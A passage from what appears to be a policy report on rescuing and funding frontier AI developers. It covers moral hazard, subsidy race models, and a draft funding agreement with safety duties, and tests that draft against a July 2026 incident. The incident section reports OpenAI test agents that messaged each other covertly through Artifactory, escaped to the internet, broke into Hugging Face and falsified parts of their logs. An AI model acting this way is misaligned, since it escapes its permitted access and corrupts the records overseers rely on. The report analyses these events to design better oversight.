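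The opposing argument is that the country can't do without some of this infrastructure. Open Markets' doubts about the technology are the weakest part of its report, and the Anthropic litigation provides good evidence against them. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and considered forcing the company to supply them. After the designation, government agencies were still discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. If a developer that ran classified systems failed, the government would need those systems to keep working. It would also need someone to guard the model weights while staff left and creditors looked for assets to sell.

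This is a reason to keep a service running and its model weights secure, not to protect shareholders. Data centres still exist after their owner goes bankrupt, and GM kept making cars during its bankruptcy. The government could lend to a bankrupt developer on condition that it keep its security team and let officials approve any buyer for its models. Sacks's point about rivals also weakens the case for saving a whole company, unless one crash hits all the developers at once.

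### Does an expected rescue encourage risk?

The main economic objection to any rescue is moral hazard. Suppose a developer has $10 billion to invest. A cautious plan returns $11 billion for certain. An aggressive plan returns either $18 billion or $2 billion with equal probability, for an average of $10 billion. A developer that bears its own losses and cares only about the average will choose the cautious plan.

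Now suppose it thinks that, if the aggressive plan fails, there is a probability *p* that the government will cover half of its $8 billion loss. The plan is then worth

½ × 18 + ½ × (2 + 4*p*) = 10 + 2*p* billion dollars.

If *p* is above one half, the developer will choose the aggressive plan, although it is worse for everyone taken together. This can happen without any promise from the government, as long as the government seems likely to give in.

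Tough terms reduce the problem. If the government would take shares worth half of whatever it paid out, the owners would gain only $2 billion from a rescue. The aggressive plan would be worth 10 + *p* billion dollars, which never exceeds the $11 billion from the cautious one. But these terms discipline only the owners. If the government repays the lenders in full, they will go on lending to risky developers at low interest rates, however much the owners lose. A rescue would have to impose losses on some lenders too, and officials avoid that in a crisis for fear that others will stop lending.

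Banks approved for TARP funds shifted toward riskier loans, which suggests that expecting a rescue encourages risk-taking. The effect on AI spending is less clear, because a developer that believes it is close to a huge market already has reason enough to gamble. Safety conditions written during a crisis can't undo risks that a company has already taken. Congress could do better by setting the terms of any rescue in advance, including control over model weights and losses for owners and lenders. A later Congress could soften those terms, but it would have to do so by public vote.

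### Would aid speed up the recipient?

The second objection is that public money or compute may help a developer build dangerous models sooner and push its rivals to cut corners to keep up. The aid changes little if the developer would have bought the compute anyway, but aid that does make a difference could well have these effects.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of the problem. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance is

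*p* = *B* × (performance compute)^β,

and its chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. Its safety is

*s* = *A* × (safety compute)^α ÷ *p*^θ.

The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each. Safety, *s*, is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is *s* ÷ (1 + *s*). With *s* = 9 it is 90 percent, and the probability that two such developers both avoid disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. The winner gets a fixed prize if there is no disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is one.

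Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies *s* by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds fall by 16 percent, and the two developers' joint chance of avoiding disaster drops from 81 to 78 percent. If θ is 0.5 instead, the odds rise by 19 percent and the joint chance rises to about 84 percent. Cheaper compute for identical developers therefore reduces safety when θ is greater than α/β. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models.

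Unless θ is quite low, a small subsidy to one developer makes a disaster more likely, for much the same reason. With a large enough subsidy, though, its rivals can no longer compete. The developer is then so far ahead that it can spend its cheap compute on safety, and the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100 percent. Jensen and colleagues warn against applying this extreme case to moderate subsidies.

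Subsidising the more careful developer is not always right either. It is the better choice if that developer believes safety is very hard to achieve and its rival thinks it trivially easy, at least when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If their beliefs differ only a little, the subsidy can backfire. It may also backfire when the careful developer simply fears a disaster more. Its rival falls behind and cuts corners to catch up, while the careful developer would have cut fewer corners if it were behind.

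The good result for large subsidies depends on some strong assumptions:

- The prize has a fixed size. If better performance is valuable in itself, a developer with no rivals left still has a reason to hurry, and Jensen and colleagues accept that the result then no longer strictly holds.
- Developers can't enter or leave the race, so no new competitor appears and nobody gives up.
- Everyone knows everyone else's abilities and chooses once, whereas real developers react to each other for years.
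- The researchers found the results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values. They did not prove them mathematically.

Even if all of this held, the public compute available today is far too small to give one developer a lead that rivals couldn't close. Realistic aid to a frontier developer would be small, and the model suggests that small subsidies can do harm. A subsidy large enough to end the race would also create a monopoly over a powerful technology, and the European Commission would struggle to approve it under its state aid rules.

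However, the aid in the model has no conditions, so the developer can use every discounted chip to go faster. Jensen and colleagues suggest that later work study a discount given in return for a promised level of safety. The promise would have to cover the developer's total spending on safety, not just its use of the public chips, because the developer could otherwise use those chips for safety and shift its own resources to other work.

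A funding condition of this kind would still let the rivals cut corners on safety. A law that set the same minimum for every developer would limit how much any of them could cut corners, without giving one of them an advantage in the race.

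## Drafting safety requirements for an AI funding agreement

Such a law may take years to pass, but a funder about to offer support can write safety requirements into the agreement now. The draft below continues the earlier example, in which a government guarantees $10 billion of a frontier developer's debt, saving the company $400 million a year for five years.

### A draft agreement

| Term | Draft |
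|---|---|
| Parties | The developer, its parent and every company that either of them controls. Contractors that train, test or host its models must admit the verifier. |
| Models covered | Every model above an agreed level of training compute or ability, including models that only staff use |
| Duties | Secure model weights, allow government testing, report incidents, accept an outside audit, reserve compute for safety research, and pause at a stated danger threshold |
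| Evidence | Logs stored where neither the models nor the staff running them can change them |
| Verifier | A firm that the funder appoints for all five years and pays from a fee on the developer |
| Payment | The guarantee starts once the verifier has a list of every copy of the weights and access to the monitoring system. Each year, $200 million of the savings goes into escrow. |
| Penalties | $20 million for each missing day of testing and $1 million for each day a report is late. A developer that hides an incident or signs a false certificate loses the escrow and repays its past savings. |
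| Waivers | An official with no responsibility for the loan decides, publishes the reason and sets an end date within 90 days |
| Exit | Repaying the debt ends the guarantee. The duties to test, report and secure weights run to the end of year five, and the escrow stays in place until then. |

Unlike the buyback rule in BAE's award, the draft binds the whole corporate group. It also covers models that only staff use. The funder would need clear statutory authority to apply the requirements to those models, since many will have been built without public money.

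A guarantee gives the funder no instalments to hold back, so the draft relies on a delayed start and on escrow instead.

The rule on logs responds to a recent problem with falsified records. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to do long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records evaluated, so that the log showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The changes were all small, but a verifier can't rely entirely on records that a model can edit.

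### Six duties, ranked by how well someone could check them

| Rank | Duty | Evidence | Who could check | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government testing before release | The tester's own record of the version, dates and access | The government tester | Submit one version and release another, or never release the model |
| 2 | Outside audit | A finished report against a published standard | The funder | Choose a friendly auditor or a narrow scope |
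| 3 | Securing model weights | A list of all copies, access logs, and attempts at theft by an outside team | A security firm or government hackers | Leave a copy off the list, or tighten controls only for the exercise |
| 4 | Incident reporting | Raw monitoring alerts, staff messages and notices from victims | The verifier, helped by whistleblowers | Define incidents narrowly, or monitor too little to notice them |
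| 5 | Pause at a danger threshold | Test results, and records of what the chips are running | The verifier or a cloud provider | Skip the test that would show the danger, or revise the threshold |
| 6 | Minimum share of compute for safety research | Chip-hours for each project, with its plans and results | Specialist researchers, with difficulty | Relabel ordinary research |

The ranking reflects a judgement about how easily each duty can be checked, not how much it would reduce risk. Government testing comes first because a release is public and the tester keeps its own records. A digital fingerprint computed from the weights would show whether the developer had released the version it submitted. The part of the duty that covers internal use is much harder to check because nobody outside the company sees that use begin. An audit comes second because the funder can easily see whether a report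 exists, but not whether it is good.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, compares the published policies of 12 companies, 11 of which already cover securing model weights. An outside team can test this security by trying to steal the weights, and the funder can see the result. Listing all the copies may be harder. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI recorded on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

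Incident reports rank lower because a verifier can't easily find what a company leaves out. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If that is right, a funder relying on public statements would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents. OpenAI may have had no duty to publish the others, so the gap doesn't show that it would break a reporting clause.

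The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested these allegations. But if a state with subpoena powers can struggle to get detailed records, a funder should write access to raw alerts into the contract before support starts.

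A verifier can confirm that a developer has stopped training a model, but it's harder to agree on when the developer must stop. Eight of the 12 policies in METR's comparison include conditions for halting development, and the thresholds tend to use words like "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic's policy, for example, depended on whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make biological and similar weapons. All 12 policies also provide for later revisions, so an agreement that refers only to "the developer's safety policy" lets the developer change the threshold. The funder should attach the version in force at signing.

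It should also add a threshold based on what a model does. In the draft, a developer must stop any run in which a model gains internet access, credentials or control of a computer without its operators' authorisation, and may restart only when the verifier agrees. Whether a model gained unauthorised access is a more factual question than whether its help to a novice is significant.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

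Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the September accord calls for outside auditors without defining who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She describes a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow audit of them and then issues a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would probably gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but she is right that two developers could both comply with the accord with audits of very different quality.

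The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a useful test of what independence requires, because the investigators took no fee. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted records of what agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data.

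But OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators could examine. The period, 26 June to 13 July, left out the first warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigators reported that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise. They accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models to do the analysis.

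Even an unpaid auditor isn't fully independent if it needs the company's permission to come back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stood by their conclusions.

The draft therefore has the funder, rather than the developer, choose the verifier and collect the fee, and the developer can't dismiss the verifier. The verifier sets its own scope. The developer may ask the funder to remove trade secrets or security details from the published report, but not from the funder's copy. Because its five-year term can't be renewed, the verifier has no contract to protect, but it may still hope for other work in a small industry. It should therefore have to wait two years after the agreement ends before taking work from the developer.

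The standard is harder to settle. Desai mentions a new service from the AICPA, an American accountants' body, and AIUC, an AI insurance company, that combines a common type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. That is a reasonable start for companies that use agents, but a frontier developer also has to contain models that nobody has tested before, so the funder would have to write and publish part of the standard itself.

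Audits after an accident also need time. The Decoder reports that METR estimates a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The agreement could require a short factual report within two weeks and a full report later.

An insurer could do some of this checking, with its own money at stake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists cases in which insurers audited their clients and enforced safety codes, but also cases in which they underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-checking. Trout, who works at AIUC, recommends a specialised insurer for catastrophic AI accidents, ideally owned by the developers it covers, and thinks this would need a government mandate. A funder could require such insurance but would still want its own verifier, since the worst accidents could cost more than any insurer can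 pay.

### What a safety compute share buys

Suppose the agreement requires a developer to raise safety research from 5 to 15 percent of its compute. The developer already uses another 10 percent to teach its coding agents not to cheat on their tasks, which it would do anyway because customers want agents that don't cheat. This work is also plausibly safety research, since agents looking for ways to cheat on a test carried out the Hugging Face attack. The developer could therefore reclassify the work as safety research and report 15 percent without changing how it uses its compute.

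Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models what a real increase in compute for safety research might achieve. The lab in the model initially uses 50 percent of its compute to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. The model covers the 18 months between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts. If the chance that humans lose control of AI during that period is assumed to be 75 percent, moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, cuts it to 51 percent in the model. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

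These two results are closer than they look. If *H* is the total hazard over the period, then

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−*H*).

*H* is 1.39 for a 75 percent chance and 0.71 for a 51 percent chance. In the other scenario, *H* falls from 0.29 to 0.15. The extra compute removes nearly half of the hazard in both cases. Customers give up services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

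The lab could take the compute from capability research instead, which would delay better AI models. In the model's baseline, the pace of research depends on the square root of its compute, so cutting its share from 50 to 40 percent slows it by about 11 percent. Which source loses less value depends largely on how much a finished AI model is worth to customers. If customers could immediately use all the chips that research no longer needs, delay loses a lot of value, and taking compute from customers is usually better. But capability research becomes the better source if it starts with more than about 64 percent of the compute. In one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of compute spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, so capability research looks like the better source there.

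Gan presents the probabilities as a scenario built on risk judgements, not as estimates. They also apply only to compute that is actually used for safety. A cloud provider can see whether chips are training a model or serving customers, but it is harder to distinguish safety research from capability research, and good safety research can make models more capable.

The duty would be easier to check if the funder counted only chip-hours that outside safety researchers control, since the verifier can confirm who used them. The agreement also has to define the total used to calculate the percentage. In 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for research on controlling superintelligent AI. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 20 percent of today's amount would be 1.25 percent of its total two years later.

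### Tiered access to public compute

For public compute, the funder can attach stricter duties to larger awards. When Britain was planning its AI Research Resource, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues suggested in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* that users who wanted more compute should have to demonstrate responsible use or submit their systems to outside review. They expected the stricter rules to affect only a few high-risk projects. The tiers below are one way to scale the duties, using the sizes of existing British awards as boundaries.

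| Tier | GPU-hours in 12 months | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20,000 | Identity check and a one-page statement of what the team will train and on what data |
| 2 | 20,001 to 150,000 | Written risk plan, review by a specialist, and a check before the second half of the award |
| 3 | More than 150,000 | Security for the weights, outside testing, and the funder's approval before publication |

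Suppose a university team uses 15,000 GPU-hours to train a small model that designs proteins, then applies for another 100,000 to train a larger one. This brings its total to 115,000 and moves it from tier 1 to tier 2. The team writes a plan for testing whether the model can design toxins, and a biologist reviews it. The funder then releases 50,000 GPU-hours. At the halfway check, the team runs the agreed tests and gets the other 50,000 if the results raise no concern. If the model is good at designing toxins, the funder can withhold the rest and waive the usual duty to publish.

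The funder has to add up awards across each research group. Otherwise six students in one group could each apply for 19,000 GPU-hours and get 114,000 between them without leaving tier 1. The funder should also move some projects to a higher tier regardless of size, because a small model trained on data about dangerous viruses may be riskier than a large one trained on weather records.

These checks are easiest when the government runs the machine. Some countries instead hand out vouchers for commercial clouds, as Davies and Vipra found in India. The funder would then need the cloud company to report how much computing each team used.

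### Duties that outlast the loan

Unlike most universities, a frontier developer can repay and leave the agreement. Suppose two years of the guarantee remain and private credit becomes cheaper, so the guarantee now saves the company $100 million a year. The company is about to release a model, and the delay from the 30-day test would cost it $500 million. If repayment ends the duty to test, the company gains $300 million by leaving, because it avoids the $500 million cost and gives up $200 million in savings. If the duty continues after repayment, the company would lose the $200 million and still have to test, so it stays.

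An exit fee of more than $300 million would also keep the company in the agreement if it planned only one release. With two releases in those two years, the company would gain $800 million by leaving, so the fee would have to exceed that. The funder would therefore have to guess the number of releases when setting the fee, whereas a surviving duty applies to each release.

The duty still needs a penalty after the guarantee ends. Under the draft, the $600 million in escrow at the start of year four stays there even if the developer repays early. As in the earlier example, that is enough to deter the developer from skipping the test while a monitor is watching. If the money were returned on repayment, the duty would remain in the agreement with little to enforce it.

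A surviving duty also makes the developer less willing to sign. A developer that foresees the fall in private interest rates expects to save $1.4 billion in total, so it could accept two delays costing $500 million each over the five years, but not three. The funder can make the duty more acceptable by promising that its testers will finish within 30 days, and by letting the release go ahead if they miss that deadline and have found nothing dangerous.

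### Testing the draft on the July 2026 break-in

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do, and many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in Artifactory, a store of software packages inside OpenAI's network, and about 700 joined the attack. The table applies the draft's pause rule and a 72-hour reporting deadline to the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

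| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the draft would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around then, an internal team noticed messages and banned internet access. | Stop the run, and report by 29 May |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders linked a test to the message board and to probing of the network. On-call staff advised that it need not stop. | Stop the test, and report by 30 June |
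| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | Report by 8 July |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after fixing the weaknesses it knew about | No restart without the verifier's agreement |
| 8–13 July | Agents got back onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face | Stop, but OpenAI had not noticed |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detected the agents' activity, linked it to the break-in and announced it | Report by 22 July |
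| 23–25 July | OpenAI locked the main model's weights and stopped training and using it | Already required by the pause |

The pause rule would have had the largest effect. A pause on 27 June would have come two weeks before the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

A pause would have prevented the attack only if the verifier had then refused a quick restart. OpenAI repaired the weakness it had found, but the agents got out through a different one that nobody knew about. A verifier who looked only at the repair might have approved the restart. But the verifier would also have had the report from May, which showed that agents kept using the same system to talk to each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July response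 did not know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen activity on it weeks before. Sending both reports to one outside verifier would have given that verifier a chance to connect them.

Existing law would have been slower, if it applied at all. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident (text published by Counsel Stack). Counted from 27 June, the deadline was 12 July, in the middle of the attack. According to Goodwin (2025), a law firm, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says European reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the attack,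 because OpenAI never meant to release it. A funder also couldn't count on seeing the reports California receives, because they are exempt from public records requests and companies can redact trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

Most of the other duties would have done little. A requirement to test models before release would not have covered the main model unless it also applied to internal use. More testing could have made things worse, since the break-in happened during a test. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Any clause that requires dangerous-capability tests should therefore also specify how the developer must contain and monitor those tests.

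Monitoring might have been the easiest protection to add. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its commercial products on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but the company wasn't using it on these tests. A requirement to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research would not have made the company use the reviewer there. A yearly auditor might have noticed that many workloads shared one password for Artifactory, but only if the audit covered the test environment.

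The draft's fines would probably have mattered less than its rule about stopping. If the report due on 30 June had arrived with the public announcement on 21 July, OpenAI would have been fined $21 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, another law firm. But the staff who let the June test continue seem to have misjudged it rather than weighed a fine against the value of finishing, and a larger fine does little to prevent a mistake that nobody recognises as a breach. The developer would have to put the stop rule into the instructions for on-call staff, and the verifier could check that with an unannounced drill.
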